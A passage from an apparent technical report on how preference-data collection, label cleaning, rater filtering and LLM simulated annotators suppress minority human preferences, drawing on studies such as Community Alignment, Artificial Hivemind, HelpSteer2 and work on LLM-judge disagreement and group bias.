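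That collection is Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It uses negatively correlated sampling throughout, with one default answer added to the first set in each conversation. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, enough to see how opinion divides on a single question. But these shared prompts are mild. The researchers had a model write them and ruled out politics, health, misinformation, human rights and emotional health, among other subjects. The exclusion of emotional health would probably leave out the grieving user. The instructions encouraged participants to raise religion, family or politics in prompts of their own, but usually only one person chose among the responses to each of those.

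### Whether models write alike

The Community Alignment study concerns the values that responses express, while *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) claims more broadly that language models give similar answers to open-ended questions. The researchers put 100 real user queries to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per model to each query. They used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers, then computed how similar the responses were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. If models write alike, collecting candidates from several of them adds little variety, which would fit the weak results with 21 models.

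Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of the main results of the Artificial Hivemind paper. The best known is that responses to a request for a metaphor about time supposedly formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 more recent models and also obtained 2,150 of the original responses. Several clustering methods found more than two groups in both sets. A language model then labelled what each response compared time to. Rivers appeared in 81% of the new responses and 90% of the old ones, and weaving in only 14% and 3%. There were many other comparisons, such as thieves, sculptors and glaciers, but each was uncommon. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

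Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned what counts as similar. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question will exceed that, since they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in the original data.

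The third result was that changing how a model samples its words does not restore variety, so developers need to change the training. The original experiment tested only one sampling method, min-p, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety in the first place. They found that rewording the prompt does make responses less similar, for example by telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery. Among responses that a language model could assign to an idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not test whether the responses were still good. (The original paper also exists in a softer wording, which describes two "visually prominent regions" and calls training one part of a broader solution.)

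Much of the original finding still holds. The reanalysis reproduced the high similarity within models, at an average of 0.81. Pairs from the original data pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and nobody disputes that the river is the dominant metaphor. But there is still no comparison with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that most of those submitted came from language models. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish an artificial hivemind, but they don't claim to show that there isn't one.

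Whether the pool has two clusters or one large one with a long tail matters less for preference data, because a rater sees two or four responses, not 750. Among the new responses that settled on a single metaphor, 85% used a river. Two responses drawn at random from these would both use a river 72% of the time, and four would all use one 52% of the time. A rater who would prefer another metaphor would often have no way to show it, even though the pool contains others. The reanalysis also supports the idea behind negatively correlated sampling, that a simple change to the prompt can make the candidates more varied.

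### Deleting and flipping labels

Even when raters do see a response that the minority prefers, their labels may not reach the reward model. Developers clean preference data to remove mistakes, and several methods use a model's opinion to find them. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Eight of the methods look for labels that a model disagrees with, in three ways:

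- GPT-4o scores both responses, and the method flags the label if the rejected response scores higher.
- Eight reward models learn from the dataset itself. The method flags the pairs with the smallest average reward margin in favour of the chosen response, between 10% and 40% of the data.
- Six existing reward models vote, and the method flags the label if a majority of them, or in a stricter version all of them, prefer the rejected response.

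The developer then deletes the flagged pairs or flips their labels so that the response the rater rejected is marked as preferred. The other five methods select data by features such as the complexity of the prompt.

Yeh and Li trained a Llama model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

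| Cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Deleting pairs generally worked better than flipping them, and deletion by majority vote gave the highest score on every dataset. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. No label is very informative for such a pair, so deleting the pair makes more sense than flipping its label. They also noticed that some flagged labels were correct.

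These results are good evidence that cleaning raises scores, but they don't show whether the deleted labels were mistakes. Yeh and Li define a bad label as one that names the worse response as the winner, which presupposes that one response is better. They measure improvement using a reward model's scores and GPT-4o's judgments, with a human check on only 50 examples. If these models favor the responses the majority prefers, deleting the minority's labels will improve the results just as deleting errors would. Yeh and Li acknowledge that there is no ground truth for preferences and that their benchmark can't measure how often cleaning removes good data.

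Suppose ten people carefully label the two cat replies and, as before, seven prefer the longer one. A reward model that fits these labels exactly gives the longer reply a margin of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. Each majority label then has a margin of +0.85 and each minority label a margin of −0.85, so a method that flags the lowest margins flags the three minority labels first. Deleting them leaves seven labels out of seven for the longer reply, and flipping them makes it ten out of ten, so a 70% preference becomes unanimous even though no rater made a mistake.

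Cleaning also makes the distinction between human and AI feedback less clear. When a committee of models deletes the labels its majority vote overrules, every remaining label comes from the original human rater. A developer could accurately describe the result as human preference data, even though the models' votes determined which preferences remained.

### Keeping only what raters agree on

Developers can filter out dissent even when all the raters are human. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the chip company Nvidia did so. Three people scored each response, and if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored it. The team then kept the three scores that agreed most. Their vendor removed raters it distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped pairs where the remaining scores for either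 response still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. In total, the dataset leaves out around half of all the annotations.

Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of this was a real improvement, because the team also clarified its guidelines for cases such as unclear prompts, but some of it came from keeping only the three closest scores. If five people score a response 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, the three closest scores are 5, 5 and 4. The response then passes the final check with an average of 4.7, though two of the five gave it the lowest possible score. The rule about consistent disagreement is also a problem, because it can apply to someone who reliably prefers short answers in a group that likes long ones.

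Wang and colleagues knew that some of the differences came from subjectivity or individual preference, and they describe the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. They had found in early tests that agreement between raters was crucial for training, and their best reward model topped RewardBench, a leading benchmark at the time. But RewardBench has only one correct response for each prompt, so a reward model can ignore minority preferences without lowering its score. The divided HelpSteer2 pairs that Zhang and colleagues counted in their study of diverging preferences come from the fuller data, not this filtered release.

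A stricter filter keeps only unanimous pairs. If three people chosen at random judge the cat replies, the probability that all three choose the longer one is $0.7^3$, or 34%, and the probability that all three choose the shorter one is $0.3^3$, or 3%. A unanimity filter would discard 63% of such pairs, and the longer reply would be the preferred one in 93% of those that remain. If people divided nine to one instead, the filter would discard only 27%. The filter therefore makes divided questions rarer in the data and overstates how much people agree on the ones it keeps.

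Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, applied such a filter to grammar correction rather than values, with language models instead of people as judges. Three models from different companies judged which of two corrections was better, and the researchers trained a reward model only on pairs where all three agreed. Four people then judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the dropped ones. At least three of the four agreed on a winner for 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the dropped ones.

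The filter therefore favours less ambiguous comparisons, as the researchers intended, but it is far from exact. People reached no such agreement on 19 of the 50 pairs where the models were unanimous, yet all of those pairs would enter training with a single winner. On the other 31 pairs, where people did agree, the unanimous models contradicted them in 7 cases. Agreement between models is only a rough sign of agreement between people, even in grammar, where one might expect tastes to differ less than in replies to the bereaved.

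### When a filter removes error, and when it removes dissent

The answer depends on how divided people really are about a pair. Suppose that a share $m$ of raters prefers the less popular response, that raters again make mistakes with probability $\varepsilon$, and that a filter deletes every label for the less popular response. The share of deleted labels that express a real preference is then

$$\frac{m(1-\varepsilon)}{m(1-\varepsilon)+(1-m)\varepsilon}$$

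With the earlier error rate of 20% and a minority of 30%, as for the cat replies, 63% of the labels the filter deletes are dissent. With a minority of 5%, only 17% are, and on a question where nobody knowingly prefers the wrong answer, the filter deletes only mistakes. Careful raters make the problem worse, because if the error rate falls to 5%, 89% of the labels deleted for the cat replies are dissent. This kind of filter suits arithmetic, code and facts, and it does the most damage when careful raters judge questions of taste or value.

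Developers can check for carelessness without considering which side a rater took. While training its participants, the Community Alignment team included tests in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise. The team removed participants who failed twice. Religion and taste in prose don't affect the result, so the test removes inattentive people from the majority and the minority alike. It doesn't identify someone who reads carefully but misunderstands a particular prompt. The team also removed people for poor written explanations of their choices. That check is less neutral, since everyone had to write in English, including participants judging responses in Hindi or Portuguese.

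The two kinds of loss can also compound each other. By design, negatively correlated sampling gives a developer more pairs on which people disagree. If the developer then deletes every label that conflicts with the predictions of a committee of reward models, the grieving user's religious reply may appear among the candidates, win the votes of devout raters, and still be missing from the training data.

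## How a simulated annotator answers when people are divided

If a language model supplies the labels and always picks the majority's favourite, a minority preference is lost even when the developer includes varied responses and discards no labels. How much of the disagreement among people appears in the dataset depends on both the model and how the developer turns its output into a label.

### Four ways to get a label from a model

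A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If a developer shows a model the two cat replies and tells it to answer "1" if it prefers the longer or "2" if it prefers the shorter, the model assigns a probability to each answer before it writes anything. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 95%, while seven people in ten prefer the longer reply. The developer can then get different labels from the same model, depending on how they use those probabilities.

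| Method | What the developer does | Label for the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | Takes the most probable token | 100% |
| Repeated samples | Draws ten answers at random, following the model's probabilities, and counts them | Usually 90% or 100% |
| Token probabilities | Reads the probabilities directly | 95% |
| Stated percentage | Asks what share of people would prefer the longer reply | Whatever number the model writes, ideally 70% |

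The greedy answer would be the same if the model had given the longer reply a probability of 70% or 51%. If the model always gives the majority's favourite the higher probability, none of the labels across many such pairs will match the minority's preference.

Repeated samples look more like a poll, but the result depends on the temperature. At temperature $T$, a token probability $p$ becomes

$$p_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

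At a temperature of $T=1$, the samples follow the model's own probabilities. A model that assigns the longer reply a probability of 70% will choose it 77% of the time at $T=0.7$ and 60% of the time at $T=2$. The developer can get any share between 50% and 100% by changing the temperature, even though nobody's preference has changed.

Only the stated percentage answers a question about people. It may be wrong, but someone can check it against a survey.

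### A model's uncertainty and people's disagreement

Let $s$ be the share of people who prefer the longer reply. A model can't know $s$ exactly, but it may have learned that some values are more plausible than others. The probability that the majority prefers the longer reply is $P(s > 0.5)$, and the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it is the expected value of $s$, $\mathbb{E}[s]$. If the model has good grounds to be sure that $s$ is 0.7, the first probability is 100% and the second is 70%. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with a split of 60 to 40. A model that is 100% confident of the majority's label is perfectly calibrated because it is right about the majority, but its confidence doesn't reflect the other 40%.

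A simulated annotator can also give an even split when people agree. Suppose that nearly all speakers of a rare language prefer one of two translations, but the model's grasp of the language is too weak to identify which. It should give each translation 50%, even though nearly all the speakers agree. A soft label of 0.5 can therefore result from a divided population or from the model's lack of knowledge. It can also result from averaging two contradictory answers when a model favours whichever response comes first, as Lee and colleagues' annotator sometimes did.

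The usual prompt for preference labels makes matters worse because the model has to pick the better response, rather than predict which one most people prefer or estimate what share of people prefer each.

### Asking for the share directly

Ni and colleagues tested how well models predict human disagreement on five datasets. One contains social media posts that people labelled as hate speech or not. Three come from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, and record whether people saw a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The last, HelpSteer2, records which of two chat responses each rater found more helpful. The researchers used only items with at least four human labels. From each dataset they took 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on which at least two people dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters.

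For an item $d$, let $p_d$ be the share of people who chose one of the two labels and $\hat p_d$ the model's estimate of that share. The first measure, variance correlation, is

$$\text{VarCorr} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(p_d(1-p_d),\ \hat p_d(1-\hat p_d)\big)$$

taken over all items. The quantity $p(1-p)$ is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split, so a high correlation means that the model expects disagreement on the items where people do disagree. The second measure, distributional alignment, is the average error in the share:

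$$\text{DistAlign} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \left|p_d - \hat p_d\right|$$

Despite the name, a lower score is better. Each measure catches errors that the other misses. If the true shares for two items are 40% and 50% and a model predicts 10% and 20%, the variance correlation is perfect, but both estimates are 30 points too low. If a model predicts 20% when the true share is 80%, it gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but predicts the wrong majority answer.

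The researchers' design had 60 settings, which combined three kinds of reasoning, five model sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, prompts with and without five worked examples, and two ways of getting the share (a stated percentage or ten samples). To save money, they did not run the ten samples on the largest models. In the first kind of reasoning, an ordinary chat model answers at once. In the second, the same model reasons step by step before it answers. The third uses a reasoning model, either DeepSeek-R1 or a smaller model derived from it, which developers train with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics and code. None of the models is newer than early 2025. The table gives the percentage of matched comparisons that the first-named option won.

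| Comparison | Closer to the human share, random items | Better at naming the majority's label, random items | Closer to the human share, contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage against ten samples | 92.5% | 28.3% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning model against chat model | 62% | 36% | 18% |
| Chat model: step by step against immediate answer | 72% | 66% | 70% |
| Examples in the prompt against none, HelpSteer2 only | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |

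Stated percentages also gave a higher variance correlation in 95% of comparisons. Samples were better only at predicting the majority's label, which is one reason agreement with a majority vote is a poor test of whether a model captures dissent. But the comparison was uneven because the two methods answered different questions. For the samples, the model had to predict how the majority of human annotators would label the item, so a flawless model would give the same answer ten times. For the percentage, it had to estimate what share of annotators would choose the label. The result confirms that a developer who wants the share should ask for it, but it doesn't show how samples would do if the model were asked each time for the answer of one randomly chosen person.

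### Why reasoning helps some models and not others

The reasoning models' results depend heavily on the items. People often agree on randomly selected items, so a model that predicts agreement will usually be close to the truth. It will be far off on contested items, where the reasoning models won only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave very different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the written labelling rules and assumed that everybody would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered how people of different backgrounds might react. The researchers suspect that training on problems with a single correct answer causes this. Too little reasoning is probably not the cause, because making the reasoning models reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

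The paper's averages qualify its claim that this training harms the prediction of disagreement. On four of the five datasets, for contested items with no examples in the prompt, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares than chat models that answered immediately. Chat models that reasoned step by step came closer than both on all five. The evidence therefore supports choosing a chat model over a reasoning model only when the chat model can reason step by step.

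For HelpSteer2, the only one of the datasets about chat responses, step-by-step reasoning reduced the chat models' average error on contested pairs from 27 percentage points to 20. Someone who knew nothing about the responses could do better by answering "50%" every time. The minority in these pairs always makes up at least a third of the raters, so that answer is never wrong by more than 17 points. The best language model, in its best setting, was wrong by 18 on average. Because a model can lower its error on contested items by hedging as well as by predicting how raters split, this measure should be read together with the variance correlation on random items, where constant hedging gets no credit.

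This affects another of the paper's findings, that small models fine-tuned on human labels predict disagreement better than large general ones. On contested HelpSteer2 pairs, the fine-tuned models' average error was only 9 to 11 points. But on random pairs their variance correlation was 0.003 and 0.020, so they had learned almost nothing about which pairs divide people and were probably predicting a near-even split for every pair. The best chat model reached 0.23 on the same random pairs without training on them. On hate speech, where they had more training examples, the fine-tuned models reached 0.43 and 0.55. Disagreement about chat responses seems harder to learn to predict, or at least seems to require more than 1,250 training pairs.

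Adding examples to the prompt worsened estimates of the human share in all 15 comparisons on HelpSteer2, but usually improved them for hate speech. The researchers have no explanation for this, so developers who add examples should test them on their own task. Larger models tended to be better at naming the majority's label in 87% of settings, but their estimates for contested items tended to be better in only 57%.

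### What survives in a judge's own scores

Developers usually ask a model for a verdict rather than the percentage of people who would give each answer, so any human disagreement would have to be recovered from the probabilities behind that verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of reading an LLM judge that scores responses or chooses between them. One takes the most probable verdict, and the other averages all possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge divides its probability between a score of 7 and a score of 8, the average preserves a slight preference that the most probable score would hide. The average agreed with human labels more often in 92 of 120 comparisons.

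Step-by-step reasoning narrowed these distributions in every setting the researchers tried. When GPT-4o chose between two responses from MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, the standard deviation of its verdicts averaged 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the model has written an argument for one response, its verdict mostly follows from that argument and no longer reflects any earlier doubt. Bai and colleagues had the same problem in Constitutional AI and forced the probabilities back towards the middle.

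So reasoning step by step helps a chat model estimate how many people would disagree, because the model can use the reasoning to consider different readers. But when the model gives its own verdict, it uses the reasoning to settle on one answer, which removes most of the spread from that verdict.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a judge's scores spread out more where people's did. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human judgments each, the correlation for GPT-4o was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the prompt. A small Llama model did about as well when it scored responses, but showed no correlation when it only picked a winner. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation, so the spread of a judge's scores reflects some of the disagreement among people, but far too little to reconstruct the distribution of their preferences.

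On ratings from HelpSteer2, the correlation for GPT-4o also varied by attribute. It was 0.36 for correctness and 0.24 for helpfulness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity. Differences in length are the most common apparent cause of divided preferences in that dataset, although the verbosity ratings measured how wordy a response was, not whether people liked it. On the version of HelpSteer2 in which people compared two responses, which is the closest to ordinary preference labelling, the researchers found no correlation and a strong bias towards one position.

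A judge's scores may be widely spread and still have the wrong shape. If half the raters love a response and half hate it, their scores form two peaks. To test whether a model judge produces this pattern, Wang and colleagues measured how much probability they would have to add to its scores to leave only one peak. For GPT-4o on a nine-point scale, they would have to add about 1%, and almost nothing after step-by-step reasoning. Its distributions look much more like one rater hesitating between neighbouring scores than like two opposed groups. A 99-point scale produced many more peaks, but largely because the model tends to give scores that are multiples of five.

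Repeated samples give a similarly weak signal of human disagreement. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked four models to name the emotions in 2,000 GoEmotions comments, ten times at each of four temperatures. They compared the entropy of the models' answers, a measure of how evenly answers spread over the options, with the entropy of the human labels. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24. A much smaller model fine-tuned on human labels from the same dataset reached 0.47. For GPT-5.4-mini, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 left the correlation at about 0.21, even though the answers became somewhat more like the human ones overall. Two open models improved from 0.16 or below to about 0.2 and then levelled off. A higher temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but it does little to make them vary most on the comments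 that people disagree about.

### Model scores against 25 ratings per item

These studies all have few human labels per item, so their estimates of the human split are rough. Jiang and colleagues, whose work on similar-sounding responses appeared in the previous section, collected more. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, they had 25 people rate each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare each of ten pairs of responses. They also scored the same responses with 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. Each language model's score was based on how predictable the response was under that model. The judges were GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model built for evaluation, each with two sets of instructions.

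Over all 500 pairs, the correlation between a model's preference and the average human preference was at best moderate, and it was lower on pairs that divided people. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.43 on all pairs to 0.25 on the most contested 60%. For a reward model from the Tulu family, it fell from 0.40 to 0.17 on the most contested 65%. Correlations also fell on pairs that many people considered similar in quality, although GPT-4o's fell only from 0.24 to 0.18 when it judged overall quality. The researchers conclude that models match human ratings less well where people's preferences differ, and that developers need better ways to model this disagreement.

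A fall of this kind could have a simpler cause. Height predicts weight less well among people who are all about the same height, and human averages may likewise vary less among contested pairs. In fact they must. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the numbers of raters who prefer each response, $C_{\text{tie}}$ the number who see a tie, and $C$ the total. Jiang and colleagues define disagreement as

$$1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}C_{\text{tie}}}{C} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{|C_1 - C_2|}{C}\right)$$

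The right-hand side follows because the three counts add up to $C$. Choosing the pairs with the most disagreement therefore means choosing those with the closest votes, whose average preference is near zero.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If a model follows the human average equally well on all pairs, and the standard deviation of the averages shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its original value, a correlation of $r$ becomes

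$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Keeping the 60% of pairs closest to zero gives $u = 0.46$ if the averages follow a bell curve centred on zero, and $u = 0.60$ if they are spread evenly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula then predicts a correlation between 0.22 and 0.28. The actual figure was 0.25, so the narrower range can explain the whole decline. The Tulu reward model should have kept a correlation of at least 0.22 but fell to 0.17, and three other reward models also fell further than the formula predicts. With 325 pairs, a gap of 0.05 is about one standard error, so this is only a hint that reward models have particular trouble with contested pairs. (The calculation is rough, since the published figures are rank correlations and the formula is for ordinary ones.)

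The experiment therefore shows that when the vote is close, a language model's score contains little information about which response more people prefer. If a developer turns that score into a hard label, the label has hardly any basis in human opinion. The experiment doesn't show that models judge divisive pairs worse than other pairs. No comparison with averages could show whether a model recognises a divided population, because an average preference of zero can mean either indifference or an even split.

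### What a panel of models adds

Disagreement between models might be a better guide than a single model's hesitation. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text classification tasks from 14 political science papers, such as deciding whether a passage concerns taxes or contains moral rhetoric. The three researchers and 13 language models, the newest being GPT-5.5, each labelled 100 texts per task using the same written rules. If a share $p$ of the models gives a text one of the two labels, their disagreement is $2p(1-p)$, which ranges from 0 when they are unanimous to 0.5 when they split evenly.

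The models disagreed much more over texts that had divided the human coders. In the seven tasks on which people agreed more, the models' average disagreement score rose from 0.075 on texts where all three coders agreed to 0.250 on texts where they didn't. In the other seven tasks, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. A score of 0.25 is roughly what an eleven-to-two split among 13 models gives. The researchers also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who disagreed more over the texts on which the models agreed least. A panel of models can therefore identify texts that are likely to divide people, including people who had no part in choosing the texts or writing the rules.

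But these disagreements were about how to apply a rule, and clearer rules could reduce them. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement between the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models also agreed more with people. Underspecified prompts cause the same kind of disagreement in preference data. But clearer instructions will not settle whether a grieving owner should get the long reply or the short one, unless the developer writes the answer into them.

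In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources and asked which response was better overall. In separate queries, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail, clarity and humour. On 23% of the pairs, the minority made up at least a third of the judges with a definite view.

Judges that chose different winners usually still agreed on how the responses differed. They agreed on 85.9% of the attributes after the researchers left out two judges with a severe position bias and counted only comparisons in which a judge gave the same answer in both orders. In one example, two responses suggest a home workout, and 19 judges split eleven to eight over which is better. All 19 rated one response more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the other more insightful.

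Part of the remaining difference comes from how much weight each judge gives each attribute. Cao and colleagues estimated these weights by predicting each judge's verdicts from the attribute comparisons. Each judge's weights were stable across two halves of its data, but weights differed between judges even when all the estimates used the same attribute comparisons. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while the newer Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. For the cat replies, two judges could both rate the longer one as warmer and the shorter one as more restrained, and still choose differently.

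However, some of the judges' disagreement is about facts. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time and on whether the final answer was correct 66% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. A split panel may therefore reflect a hard question with a right answer rather than a matter of taste, and a person would have to look at the pair to tell which.

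People may disagree in a similar way. Seven raters judged 21 cases on which the models had differed, and agreed 58% of the time on the winner but 93% of the time on the attributes. The sample is small and deliberately selected, and it doesn't show that people hold the models' priorities in the same proportions. The weight a model gives each attribute comes from its training, so the division within a panel depends on which models the developer includes. If eight of 19 judges prefer one workout, it doesn't follow that 42% of people do, and adding several versions of one model could change the figure even if public opinion stayed the same. Cao and colleagues also show that fitting new weights to a dataset's existing labels raises the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. This can bring a judge closer to a chosen standard, but each dataset has a single set of weights,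 so the same standard still applies to everyone.

A panel is therefore best used to decide which pairs people should look at. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this for text classification, where researchers would review the texts the models disagree on and improve their rules. For preference data, a developer could send the pairs the models disagree on to a large and varied group of raters and record how many choose each response.

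This only helps with pairs on which the models differ. People may also be divided where a panel of models is unanimous, as they often were in Ryu and colleagues' grammar correction study. The problem may be more serious for questions of values. Nearly all of the 21 models in the Community Alignment study leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers. If they judge as they write, a panel of them would almost unanimously choose the secular reply to a grieving user, and a developer who sends people only the pairs that models disagree on would never ask a devout rater about that pair.

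## Whether some social groups lose more than others

The devout rater belongs to a recognisable group, but people in the minority on a pair may have nothing else in common. Suppose the 30% who prefer the shorter cat reply are spread evenly among men and women, young and old, religious and secular. A simulated annotator that always picks the longer reply then disagrees with 30% of every group. A comparison between groups would show no difference, even though the minority preference is lost in all of them.

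An annotator can agree less with one group than another only if the groups' preferences differ. If a share $s_A$ of group A and a share $s_B$ of group B prefer the longer reply, an annotator that picks it matches $s_A$ of the labels in group A and $s_B$ of those in group B, a gap of $|s_A - s_B|$. Over many pairs, these gaps add up if the annotator keeps choosing what one group prefers, and otherwise they largely cancel out.

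### Agreement with different groups of raters

The main evidence against a consistent group bias comes from *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used four datasets that record raters' gender and education, three of which also record race. In two datasets, people judged whether online comments were toxic; in the third, how offensive comments were; and in the fourth, how polite emails were. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the texts using three differently worded prompts, producing 75,223 labels.

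The researchers recorded whether each model label matched each human label, then used logistic regression to predict a match from the rater's traits, the prompt and how much people disagreed about the text. They divided raters into two groups for each trait. The table shows which group's labels the models matched more often, although some of the differences for politeness were not statistically significant.

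| Dataset and task | Race | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality, toxicity | Non-white | Not men | No college degree |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | White | Not men (GPT-4o mini only) | No college degree |
| POPQUORN, politeness | White | Not men | College degree |
| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | Not recorded | Men | No significant difference |

Within a dataset, the three models generally agreed more with the same group, but that group differed between datasets. The differences in agreement were small. Brown and colleagues report agreement probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 appears to mean no difference between the two groups. If so, a value of 0.55 means the odds of agreeing with one group are 1.22 times the odds of agreeing with the other. A model that matched 70% of one group's labels would then match about 74% of the other's.

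By far the strongest predictor of agreement was label entropy, a measure of how divided the human raters were:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}{\log n}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of raters who gave label $x$, and $n$ is the number of possible labels. $H$ is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when raters split evenly. The more divided people were about a text, the less often a model agreed with any one of them. Brown and colleagues point out that this is partly arithmetic. If raters split 70 to 30 on whether a comment is toxic, $H$ is 0.88 and no single label can match more than 70% of them. They also see the result as a sign that models struggle with texts that people find ambiguous, but a model that always chose the majority label would produce it too. The study is good evidence against a large, consistent group bias on these tasks, and its strongest result is what we would expect if simulated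 annotators suppress dissent on individual items.

The paper concludes that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when language models label data. This conclusion is broader than the evidence, as the paper partly acknowledges in its limitations section. The texts are all in English, and the three models date from 2024. Rating toxicity is also a different task from choosing between two responses. For example, a religious and a secular rater may agree that a comment is insulting but want different replies when they are grieving.

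For race and gender, the reversals between datasets follow group size, with the models agreeing more with whichever group had more raters. White raters were a minority in NLPositionality (296 against 766) and a majority in both POPQUORN datasets, and men outnumbered others only in the Wikipedia data. This may be a coincidence, since there are only seven such comparisons, two of the pools were almost evenly split, and the prompts included no information about who the raters were. Education doesn't fit the pattern, because on offensiveness the models agreed more with people without degrees, who were only a third of the raters. The reversals do show that the models don't generally favour white people or men, but small groups may still do worse than large ones.

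### What a group average can hide

Two-way groupings such as white and non-white combine people who may have little in common. In this invented example, a simulated annotator seems to treat groups A and B equally:

| Raters | Number of people | Share of their labels that the annotator matches |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 70% |
| Group B | 100 | 70% |
| Larger community within B | 80 | 75% |
| Smaller community within B | 20 | 50% |

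The 20 people in the smaller community do much worse than everyone else, but group B's average hides this because the other 80 do slightly better than group A. Averaging over pairs can also hide a loss. Suppose an annotator matches a devout rater's labels on 70 of 90 everyday pairs and on none of ten pairs about religion. Its overall agreement with that rater is 70%, the same as with a second rater whose labels it matches on 63 of the everyday pairs and seven of the religious ones.

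In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) combined several traits and found a more consistent pattern. They tested four small Qwen and Llama models on four datasets of hate speech, offensive or violent content and unacceptable comments. On three of the datasets, the models were least aligned with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. On the fourth, the least aligned group depended on the model. Brown and colleagues could not have found such a pattern, because they looked at gender, race and education separately and did not consider age or region.

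The size of this misalignment is hard to judge. Lai and colleagues scored how unusual each human label was, given the model's probabilities, and summarised each rater by the three quartiles of these scores. They represented the model by the quartiles of the scores for "ghost predictions", labels that no human rater gave. They compared the two sets of quartiles by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size. A rater with quartiles of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 therefore counts as identical to one with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, even though the second rater's labels are more unusual given the model's probabilities. The result can rank groups, but it doesn't give the share of a group's labels that a model would get wrong. Lai and colleagues suspect that the models' training text causes the misalignment, but they did not test this.

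In a ghost prediction, the model gives a label that no rater chose, so the majority's choice is lost as well as the minority's. The larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were more confident in these predictions than the smaller ones.

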